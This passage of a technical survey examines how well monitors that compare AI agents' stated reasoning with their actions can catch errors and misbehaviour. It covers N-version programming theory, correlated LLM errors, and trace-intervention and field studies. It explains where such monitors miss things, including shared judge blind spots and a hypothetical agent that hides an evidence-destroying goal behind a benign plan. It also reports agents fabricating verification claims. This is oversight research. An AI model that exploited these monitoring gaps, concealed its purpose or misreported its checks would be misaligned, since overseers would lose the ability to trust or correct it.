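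Three-way voting would gain nothing in this example, because on a hard input a majority of three versions fails half the time, as often as a single version does. If more than half of all versions fail on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case, in which no more than 10% of versions fail on any input and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five under the independence formula.

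The formula describes an average over possible programs. Two particular versions may share no failures, and comparing them then works very well, but a developer can learn this only by testing those two.

### Deliberately different methods

If teams use different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. With difficulty θA under one method and θB under the other, the result becomes

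P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if versions written with different methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. In the table, each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, and half of the versions that teams write with that method fail on them.

| Share of hard inputs that the methods have in common | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
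|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 100 times as high |
| 10% | 0.025% | 10 times as high |
| 1% | 0.0025% | The same |
| None | 0 | Lower |

Versions built by different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent versions would. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't settle it at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also warn that a very different method can still be a bad choice, because its versions may fail so often that pairing one with a version from the better method does worse than using two versions from the better method.

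### The repeat with coding agents

N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one. The software-engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used language models to repeat the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and gave each one attempt. Forty-eight configurations produced a program that passed 200 tests and went on to the million-input trial.

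Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio in 1986 was ten, but the lower ratio here doesn't show that agents fail more independently than students. One very poor program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and pairs that include it account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, the expected count would drop to about 30, while the observed count would still be at least 419.

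Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the three points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and under several agent systems. Among the programs that failed at least once, there were 146 pairs written in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

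A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification left unclear whether a program should compare the angle inside three points with one limit or the angle outside them with another. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rounding rule can make them differ in borderline cases, and only one was treated as correct.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one very poor program; without it, the mean for single programs would be about 173. The share with no failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups. No group failed more than 419 times, but voting did not protect any group in which two programs shared the circle mistake.

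Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a broader study from July 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave twelve models 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They then measured how much a three-way vote improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently.

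| What the three programs have in common | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting style | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. With five programs, the figure for a single model was only 24%. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same root cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged.

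These percentages are rough guides for today's agents. The study left out the largest frontier models, and its independence baseline treats all tests of a given type as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that unequal difficulty alone can produce joint failures, so the correlation doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

### Voting hides faults and comparison reveals them

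A voter is meant to keep a system running. If two of three programs give the right answer, the voter passes it on, so the third program's fault does no harm and may go unnoticed. A comparison between two programs has no majority to follow, so it can only report a disagreement. It raises an alarm even when both programs are wrong, unless they give the same wrong answer.

Knight and Leveson's count of 1,255 includes joint failures in which the wrong results differed. One of their critics objected that a redundant system gives a wrong answer only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, which is right for a flight computer that has to keep working. Most agents can safely stop and ask a person, so the critic's definition suits them better, and counts of joint failures overstate how much a comparison would miss.

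How often errors match depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. The launch decision in the missile program is yes or no, so two wrong decisions for the same input always match, whereas two wrong lists of 241 results can differ in many places.

This gives a way to break down the recall ceiling d, the share of misbehaviour that involves a mismatch. Let j be the chance that the second source is wrong when the first one is. Let q be the chance that, when both are wrong, they match. A comparison misses only the cases in which both happen, so

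d = 1 − jq

| j | q | Recall ceiling d | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 99.5% | Independent versions that each fail on 0.5% of inputs |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | Versions from the hard-input example, with yes-or-no outputs |
| 50% | 20% | 90% | The same versions, with outputs that can be wrong in many ways |
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% | Two sources with nearly all their errors in common (invented values) |

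Measuring j and q requires a way of knowing the right answer that doesn't rely on agreement. Knight and Leveson criticise two earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, which could never have revealed an error that both versions made. A developer who counted every agreement between trace and action as good behaviour would likewise miss any error common to both.

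### One model as the source of both reasoning and action

For an agent, j is the chance that the stated reasoning is wrong when the action is wrong, and q is the chance that wrong reasoning and a wrong action are consistent with each other. Both are probably high for errors that begin before the model states its plan.

Because the trace and the action share weights and context, an ambiguous request can mislead both, as the unclear angle rule misled some of the coding agents. The closest measurement of such shared errors is the 27% figure for three programs from one model. That figure probably understates the problem for an agent, because each program was a separate attempt that started from the problem statement, while an agent's action follows a trace that already contains the error.

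Two separate programs give the same wrong output only if their errors happen to match. But a model reads its plan before it acts, so if the action depends on the plan at all, a bad plan will tend to produce a matching bad action. This pushes q towards 100%.

For slips, such as a wrong file name after a correct plan, j is zero and a perfect check catches every case. An agent's d therefore depends on its mix of slips and bad plans. The 78% recall that Yu and colleagues report on driving data covers only reliable traces, for which j is low, so an operator who runs the check on every trace should expect a lower ceiling on recall.

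A developer could make the monitor more like N-version programming by giving the user's request to a different model, asking what action it would take, and comparing its answer with the agent's action. This would catch some bad plans that the agent carries out faithfully. But it would cost more and raise many false alarms, since most tasks have several acceptable next steps, and both models could still misread an ambiguous request.

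### A judge with the same blind spots

Correlated errors can also weaken the judge. A judge can detect some mismatches from the text alone, without working out what the agent should have done, such as when the trace names one file and the command deletes another. It can detect others only if it interprets the command correctly. Suppose an agent writes that it will copy new files to a backup, then runs a synchronisation command with an option that also deletes old files there. If the judge misinterprets that option in the same way as the agent, it will score the trace and the command as a match.

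Two papers from 2025 suggest that such overlaps are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al.) evaluated more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This directly measures q for that kind of question. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al.) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

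The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models will fail together more or less often. Both 2025 papers found that stronger models made more similar errors, and Kim and colleagues found this even across providers. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, although programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. The 2025 papers looked at answers to questions, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program failed. Neither task is the same as comparing a trace with an action, so a developer needs to measure the overlap in failures on the agent's own work.

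Shared blind spots also make a judge look better in testing than it is in use. Test cases are easy to create by swapping wrong actions into harmless transcripts, but these cases mostly resemble slips. Suppose a judge catches 95% of slips, and so scores 95% on a test made entirely of them, but catches only 10% of the mismatches that come from a false belief it shares with the agent. If slips make up 80% of all mismatches, it catches 78% overall. If slips make up only 20% of the harmful mismatches, it catches 27% of those.

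Choosing a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, because Nogueira and colleagues gained much more from changing the model than from changing the prompt. Their results also suggest that telling the agent's own model to act as a sceptical reviewer would make its errors only slightly more independent. But the judge also has to be good, since the best pairing of models in their study reached a reliability of 97%, while the strongest model alone reached 98%.

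Knight and Leveson recommended an approach from hardware design. Hardware engineers look for ways that parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on separate teams to produce different faults by chance. For the backup command, a developer could first run it on a disposable copy of the files and give the judge a list of what it deleted. The judge could then detect the mismatch even if it had misinterpreted the option.

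## Intervention experiments: does the action depend on the stated reasoning?

A bad plan leads to a matching bad action only if the action depends on the plan. Agreement between the two doesn't establish this dependence, because an unfaithful reasoning trace can also match the action. To test for it, researchers alter the trace, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes. If a driving model still brakes after a researcher replaces its plan to brake with a plan to accelerate, something other than the plan is causing the braking.

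### How researchers alter a trace

A language model continues whatever text is in its context, so a researcher can stop it at the end of its reasoning trace, substitute different reasoning, and let it produce an action as if it had written the substitute.

| Change to the trace | Example | What a changed action suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Delete the second half | The missing text mattered, or the cut itself disturbed the model |
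| Filler | Replace the text with as many dots | The model needs more than extra length |
| Edit | Turn "nudge left" into "nudge right" | The action depends on that statement |
| Swap | Insert a trace from another situation | The action depends on the trace as a whole |
| Paraphrase | Put the same plan in other words | The model reacts to wording as well as meaning |

The paraphrase serves as a control. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measure the distance D between two planned vehicle paths and compute

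effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

A model that reacts equally to any change of wording scores zero. Another control is to reinsert the model's own trace unaltered, which should change nothing.

### Agents that act on substituted reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, archive log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background event switched a file's lock on or off. The announcement included the file's name but not its new state, so the agent had to work out from the history whether the file was locked.

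At 400 saved decision points, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 3 of its 52 attempts to move or delete a file when it had its own reasoning. With an empty reasoning trace it did so in 21 of 43 attempts, and with dots of the same length as its reasoning in 27 of 58, so the content of the reasoning made the difference.

The researchers then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. With their own reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. With the same reasoning and an unlocked file, they moved it in 45 and 41 pairs, so whether the file started out locked had little effect once the reasoning was fixed.

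In a harder version, the lock had switched once since the start. With the reasoning swapped, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4 without the swap. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file either way, doing so in 12 of 303 pairs with the swap and 7 without it.

Editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one of the simpler pairs. The action seems to follow the trace's conclusion about what to do more than the individual facts leading up to it, so a judge has reason to compare the action with the final plan.

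Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and its preferences from its choices. The belief–action gap is the expected value that the model loses by making its chosen move instead of the best move under those beliefs:

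gap = max over a′ of E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

Here a is the chosen move, a′ ranges over the possible moves, V is the estimated value of where a move leads, and E averages over the situations the model might believe it is in. Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. The estimates are rough, since the fitted preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, but they suggest that reasoning helped the model act on what it already knew.

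The same team transplanted the beginning of the model's reasoning for one decision into another and had it choose immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had made in the actual situation.

Inserting a single sentence that claimed the model's second choice was correct could have a similar effect. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move less than 70% probability, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

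When nothing was inserted into the trace, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the model explicitly announced its choice, its preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). A match between a late announcement and the move is therefore weak evidence that the announcement caused the move.

### Edits that models ignore or repair

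Other models depend much less on what they have written. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four tasks where a fixed rule connects an intermediate structure to the answer. In one task, the model fills in a true-or-false checklist for a chemistry answer, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true items. If a researcher changes an item, the correct grade changes by a known amount.

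On three of the tasks, the model's answer matched both the original and the edited structure about 20 percentage points less often than it matched the original. The gap was largest for Qwen3-235B, the largest model, when it predicted the output of short programs. Its answer matched its original step-by-step record in 74% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited record in only 16%. It probably didn't need the record because it could work out the output directly from the program.

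Some of these failures were errors in applying the rule. When the model instead passed the structure to a software tool that applied the rule exactly, the gap fell below 3 points in most configurations.

Models can also detect and correct a bad step in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning traces of nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. The seven kinds of alteration ranged from paraphrases to invented facts. The models mostly still reached the right answer when they continued from the altered traces. They recovered less well from early alterations, and smaller models did worse than larger ones. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait". Irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen the trace by more than 200%.

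These results are compatible with those of Okcu and colleagues, who made the model act immediately after the inserted sentence. An error has less influence when the model can reconsider it before acting. A judge therefore has to take a trace's corrections into account, because comparing the action with an abandoned step would produce a false alarm.

### Driving models

A vision-language-action model turns images and text into movements. Several such models for driving write a short reasoning trace before they plan a path. *ORION* (2025) describes one of these models, also called ORION, and states that its path follows the reasoning instruction. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator by replacing ORION's own trace with different text. One replacement was a trace that ORION had written before braking.

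| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change in distance at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Trace that had preceded braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts" repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected the path regardless of its meaning. By contrast, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 changed its path in the direction the text implied. On an empty road, inserting reasoning about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened its planned path at 2 seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and inserting reasoning in favour of accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the text about a car was inserted continuously, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting each model's own trace changed nothing.

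Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles in the simulated road while inserting text stating that the way was clear. With this text, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four, but it stopped every time for a stationary car filling the lane. Without the text, it always stopped.

Ranking the two models by observed agreement alone would have put them in the wrong order. ORION's path agreed with its stated intention at least 74% of the time in every situation, while Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% at middle distance from a stopped car. Part of that drop was harmless, because the vehicle had already slowed to a crawl while its stated intention was still to slow down.

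The simulator's images differ from the real footage NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on, which probably exaggerates the influence of the text. On real footage, Manalu and colleagues found that rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved its path at most 19% as much as blanking its cameras did. They also found that another model, AutoVLA, could act in line with its reasoning without depending much on it. On one dataset, AutoVLA went left or right as stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but changing the meaning of its reasoning moved its path only 0.5% to 8% as much as blanking its cameras did. Alpamayo 1.5 went the stated way in just 71 of 155 scenes. This measure of direction is crude, since a vehicle that nudges left on a road bending right may still end up to the right.

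Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, hid the trace from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that plans the path. Its average driving score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10. This suggests the trace wasn't helping on average, though some paths could have improved while others got worse. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that, in simulation, correcting the same model's faulty traces as it drove made its paths more accurate. The trace seems to influence Alpamayo 1.5's paths, though probably less than its camera input does.

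### Training for better actions or for dependence

Training can improve the action without improving the reasoning. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In 200 driving samples, the later model's path was often closer to the human driver's even when its reasoning was no better or had become worse. Training can also improve the reasoning while making the action worse. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a trial that rewarded only the quality of the reasoning. The reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the paths became less accurate and agreed less with the reasoning.

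An obvious remedy is to reward dependence itself. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with Qwen3-8B as an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was

r = 1 + 0.3 × dep for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full trace differs from the decision after a shortened one. The training did not increase the model's dependence on the content of its reasoning, and its decisions were no better than with a reward for accuracy alone.

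The filler control suggests why. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke up at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the trace pushed it towards speaking up, and replacing the missing part with filler changed even more decisions. A model can therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a complete trace, whatever the trace contains. After allowing for this, Mendi and Bent still found that the content of the reasoning modestly affected the untrained model's decisions.

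Foutter and colleagues also found little benefit from a reward based on swapped reasoning. With it, 43.9% of traces passed all the consistency tests, compared with 43.4% when the reward was for accurate paths alone. Rewarding consistency directly, with a trained judge, raised the figure to 61.4% but made path errors about 4% larger. They also tested the models on 66 scenes with artificial hazards. The model trained for consistency gave a suitable response with matching reasoning in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. These numbers are too small to show much.

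### The dilemma for a consistency check

If an action closely follows the reasoning, a false premise in the reasoning carries over into the action. In 75 test cases from Mouseli and Moayedi, a file's lock had just switched on. In 21 of them, Qwen3-8B still moved the file after reasoning about it, and each time its trace concluded that the file was unlocked. Because each action matched the stated plan, even a perfect consistency check would have caught none of these errors.

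If the action largely ignores the reasoning, mismatches become common. Wagner and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 50% to 97% of unusual driving scenes, depending on the model. Mismatches can be informative when the reasoning trace is a good second opinion. In eight of the ten models, the stated action was usually better than the planned path when they disagreed. But in Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, which drove best, the path was usually better. An operator would need to know which kind of model was driving to interpret an alarm.

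A made-up example shows what partial dependence could offer. Suppose that 200 of an agent's 10,000 plans are wrong, that acting on a wrong plan is always harmful, and that when the agent rejects a wrong plan it does something harmless instead. Under tight dependence, the agent follows all of its wrong plans, and it departs harmfully from 0.1% of good plans and harmlessly from another 0.1%. Under partial dependence, it follows half of its wrong plans, and it departs harmfully from 0.2% of good plans and harmlessly from 0.5%. Under loose dependence, it follows 10% of its wrong plans, and it departs harmfully from 2% of good plans and harmlessly from 30%.

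| Dependence on the plan | Harmful actions | Harmful actions flagged | All alarms | Alarms that reveal a wrong plan or a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 210 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Partial | 120 | 20 | 169 | 71% |
| Loose | 216 | 196 | 3,316 | 11% |

Partial dependence gives the most informative alarms here because the agent follows good plans but rejects half of the bad ones. Recall is still only 16%, since the check misses every wrong plan the agent carries out. The example also assumes that the part of the model that chooses the action can recognise a bad plan. Alpamayo 1.5 did so for a car blocking the lane but usually not for a pedestrian, so a real model may reject only the most obvious errors.

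The opposite approach is to make the action follow the plan. Wagner and colleagues extracted the stated driving actions and had a simple model of vehicle motion carry them out. This improved driving in eight of ten models but made it worse in the two Alpamayo models. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes a design that converts the stated decision into a speed profile for the path planner and trains the planner to follow it. The better such a design works, the fewer mismatches there are for a consistency check to detect. Wagner and colleagues observe that safety then depends on whether the stated plan is good.

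For an agent that uses tools, the most promising arrangement is to let the plan control the action but obtain the important facts separately. Before moving a file, software could query the file's lock and compare the answer with the premise in the trace. That would have exposed all 21 of Qwen3-8B's errors, and the consistency check could then be used mainly to catch mismatches between plan and command. Removing the source of confusion also helps. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, these errors fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run of the 75 cases.

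Independent facts are harder to obtain on the road, where a monitor may have to judge the reasoning trace against the same camera images the driving model used. The monitor in *When Reasoning Helps Action* caught 71% of incorrect traces, according to an independent model's assessment of 100 scenes. That is useful, but the monitor may miss some of the same things the driving model misses.

### What the experiments leave open about deliberate misbehaviour

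None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to conceal something. They measure how much a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning in particular tasks, and that dependence may not carry over to misbehaviour. An agent may need written reasoning to work out which files are locked, but it needs hardly any to delete one. Somov and colleagues' program-prediction results show that a capable model can bypass its written steps when it has an easier route to the answer. A model could do the same when a harmful action is simple to choose.

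Strong dependence wouldn't establish that the trace is honest either. A model could write that it is "cleaning up old logs" when its purpose is to destroy evidence, and then act on that plan. Swapping the trace would change the action, so the model would pass the test even though its purpose never appeared in the trace. ORION shows that text can also steer an action through patterns unrelated to the text's ordinary meaning, even when there is no intent to deceive. A judge that reads for meaning would miss this influence.

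The intervention may change the behaviour under study. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested often expressed doubt after an alteration, and a model that detected inserted text in its trace could behave more carefully than usual. Researchers also need access to the trace to replace it, so most of this evidence comes from small open models. Even among those, how much the action depended on the stated reasoning varied greatly with the model and the task. A developer would therefore have to repeat the experiments on the agent being monitored, including on tasks where misbehaviour would be easy and rewarding.

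## Observation of working agents: how often actions depart from reasoning in ordinary use

Researchers who swap or edit a reasoning trace create mismatches between reasoning and action on purpose, so their experiments don't show how often a consistency check would raise an alarm in normal work. Measuring that requires reading the records of agents that nobody has interfered with and counting the mismatches. Most of these mismatches look like slips, and they are common enough to cause trouble for anyone using the check to find misbehaviour.

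### Mismatches per step and per run

Bouzenia and Pradel counted by hand how often actions departed from reasoning in three agents that fix software bugs. They sampled 40 runs of each agent, about ten of them successful, for a total of 120 runs and 2,822 steps. Team members labelled whether each action carried out the thought before it and discussed doubtful cases with colleagues.

| Agent | Average steps per run | Steps with a mismatch | In successful runs | In failed runs | Runs expected to contain a mismatch |
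|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 34 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 38% |
| OpenHands | 29 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 61% |
| AutoCodeRover | 6 | 3.7% | 0% | 4.8% | 20% |

The last column is a calculation, not a count. If each step has an independent chance m of a mismatch, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For RepairAgent this gives 1 − 0.986³⁴, or 38%, and the actual figure was 13 of 40 runs, or 33%. The calculation also works when applied separately to successful and failed runs. It predicts a mismatch in 16% of the successful runs, which averaged 22 steps, and 1 of 10 had one. For the failed runs, which averaged 40 steps, it predicts 43%, and 12 of 30 had one. So this agent's mismatches seem to have been scattered roughly at random across its runs, although 40 runs are too few to rule out some clustering.

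Of the 40 runs, 30 failed, including 12 of the 13 that contained a mismatch, so an alarm would have raised the chance of failure only from 75% to 92%. Some of that increase reflects the length of the runs. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 steps, so a failing run has more chances to include a mismatch. The rest of the increase could be luck, since only ten runs succeeded.

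Failure here means that the agent didn't fix the bug, and Bouzenia and Pradel report no sabotage or deceit. An operator who ran a perfect consistency check on RepairAgent to look for misbehaviour would have had to review one run in three, and would have found things like the empty patch. The per-step rates in the table are estimates of b in the precision formula from control engineering, where b is the share of good actions that involve a mismatch. All of them are above 1%, and even 1% was too high for useful precision when misbehaviour is rare.

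These agents are old. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which Bouzenia and Pradel describe as prone to trivial mistakes. AutoCodeRover's logs don't separate thoughts from actions cleanly, so the researchers had to extract them with a rule of thumb, and some of its mismatches may be extraction errors. Newer models probably have fewer mismatches per step, but they also work for much longer. If an agent has a mismatch in only 0.1% of its steps and runs for 500 steps, 39% of its runs will contain at least one, about the same share as for RepairAgent.

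### The 13.2% figure and newer models

People often cite 13.2% as the rate at which agents' actions contradict their reasoning. The number comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAST, a classification of failures in systems where several agents work on a task and exchange messages. "Reasoning-action mismatch" is one of its 14 failure types. The data came from 1,642 runs, mostly with models of GPT-4o's generation.

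The original does give 13.2%, but the shares of the 14 failure types add up to 100%, so the figure is a share of all the failures that the researchers labelled. It does not directly measure how many steps or runs contain a mismatch. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure in a list of 14 percentages identical to those in the original, so this is not a second measurement.

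Rates per run are available for three newer models, all released in 2025. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied the classification to 310 runs in which an agent had to diagnose faults in a computer cluster. The table's last column divides the mismatch rate by the number of failure types per failed run, so it is roughly comparable with the 13.2%.

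| Model | Failure types per failed run | Runs with a mismatch | Mismatches as a share of all failure labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.6 | 31% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.7 | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3 | 94% | 18% |

The last column is approximate because the article gives a mismatch rate specifically for failed runs only for Kimi-K2. Even so, the two ways of counting give very different impressions. The share of labels that are mismatches is fairly close to the 2025 figure for all three models, but the share of runs with a mismatch ranges from under a third to nearly all.

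Kimi-K2 may not have many more mismatches per step than RepairAgent, because its 92% rate is per run. At RepairAgent's rate of 1.4% per step, a run of about 180 steps would have a 92% chance of containing a mismatch. The Kimi-K2 figure may also cover a broader category of behavior. Sebin and colleagues describe Kimi-K2 as often identifying the right next step and then running a redundant or irrelevant command, while Bouzenia and Pradel counted repeated actions separately from mismatches.

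The article is inconsistent about how much these mismatches matter. It first lists them among the flaws that distinguish failed runs from successful ones, then calls them recoverable and "often present, but not always decisive". The second description fits better with the idea that agents make many small mistakes and correct most of them. If so, operators would learn very little from an alarm that went off in nearly every run.

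Comparing actions with an agent's opening plan would produce even more alarms. Jha and colleagues, who used the same set of diagnostic tasks, found that agents running on o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated investigation plans in over half of cases. Sometimes new evidence had made a step pointless and the agent hadn't updated its plan. In other cases the agent lost track of the step as its context grew, or concluded too early that it had found the cause. The first is mostly a record-keeping problem, but the other two can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and a monitor that only checks off the steps of a plan can't distinguish between the three.

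### Mistakes that the reasoning and the action share

Many failures start before the agent decides what to do. Bouzenia and Pradel also labelled how each agent's next thought related to the result it had just received. RepairAgent misread 3.4% of results and OpenHands 3.3%, so misreadings were more common than mismatches between thought and action in the first agent and about as common in the second. AutoCodeRover misread none, but 6.2% of its results had no influence on its next thought. In one run, RepairAgent was told that its last fix was empty, and it planned to look for empty function arguments in the code. If it had carried out that plan exactly, a comparison of thought and action would have found nothing wrong.

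In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined this kind of error in 95 failed runs from public collections. For each run, an annotator traced the earliest mistake that led to the failure and looked for evidence in the record that contradicted it. In 68 runs (72%), such evidence appeared before the failure. An agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, acknowledged it but continued anyway in 19, and acted on it in only seven.

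The first group is especially hard for a consistency check because an action based on a mistaken belief can match the trace perfectly, as when an agent took a folder of customer records for temporary files. The check compares only the thought and the action, so it misses contrary evidence in a tool's result. A judge that also received the results could catch some of these errors, but it would then be checking whether the reasoning fits the facts, which is a different and larger task.

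A monitor has a better chance of catching the second group. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. The contradiction is in the agent's own text, so a judge that reads the whole trace might flag it, though it would miss it if it read only the final decision.

Wang and colleagues also use an earlier run from a simulated software company to illustrate how errors can connect. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat where to find some code. It decided to rename its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. There was one good opportunity for a consistency check to catch a mismatch, when the agent messaged the wrong person, because the renaming followed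 from the agent's own decision and each turn of waiting matched what it believed about its situation.

Mismatches were still common in the 95 failed runs. The annotator applied the MAST mismatch label to 43 of them (45%), including 15 of the 25 runs that began with a fabrication, in which an agent asserted a fact it hadn't observed or claimed a check it hadn't performed. Fabrications are a promising target for a consistency check because software can compare a claim such as "I verified the address" with the log of tool calls. But the label can apply anywhere in a run, so an alarm might have come too late to help. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often successful runs would trigger the same alarm.

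Alarms don't help much if the agent itself has to act on them. Someone or something noticed a deviation in 29 of the runs, most often the agent that had made the mistake or the agent coordinating the work. None of the responses completely removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying belief, and then got stuck in a slightly different way. An operator who feeds a mismatch alarm back to the agent and asks it to try again could easily end up with reasoning and action that agree but still contain the original mistake.

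Several limitations make the study's percentages rough. The annotator was a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators. In the 88 runs where they could compare Claude's choice of starting point with an earlier human label for the decisive mistake, the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time. Claude also read each run to the end before looking for evidence, which a live monitor can't do. Despite the study's title, most of the runs were short, with a median of 33 steps in one main group and 9 in the other.

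Jha and colleagues reached a different conclusion about unused evidence. In their diagnostic tasks, the agents usually hadn't fetched the evidence they needed, and they rarely had it and ignored it. The difference may come from the tasks, since a cluster under investigation produces far more data than an agent can read. This difference affects the choice of remedy. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, although nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge to test this. If the evidence never entered the transcript, a judge that reads only the transcript can't use it, and the monitor would need to query the system itself.

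Some apparent mismatches are caused by the software around the model. In 25 of 58 runs in one part of the collections, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A check that compared the final answer with the reasoning would correctly flag these runs, but investigating the model would waste time.

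An operator could reduce the number of alarms by checking only actions with lasting effects outside the agent's own workspace. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system, so this rule would have produced alarms in at most three. It would also have missed nearly all of the failures, which is acceptable if the monitor is meant to prevent damage but not if it is meant to improve the agent's work.

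### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

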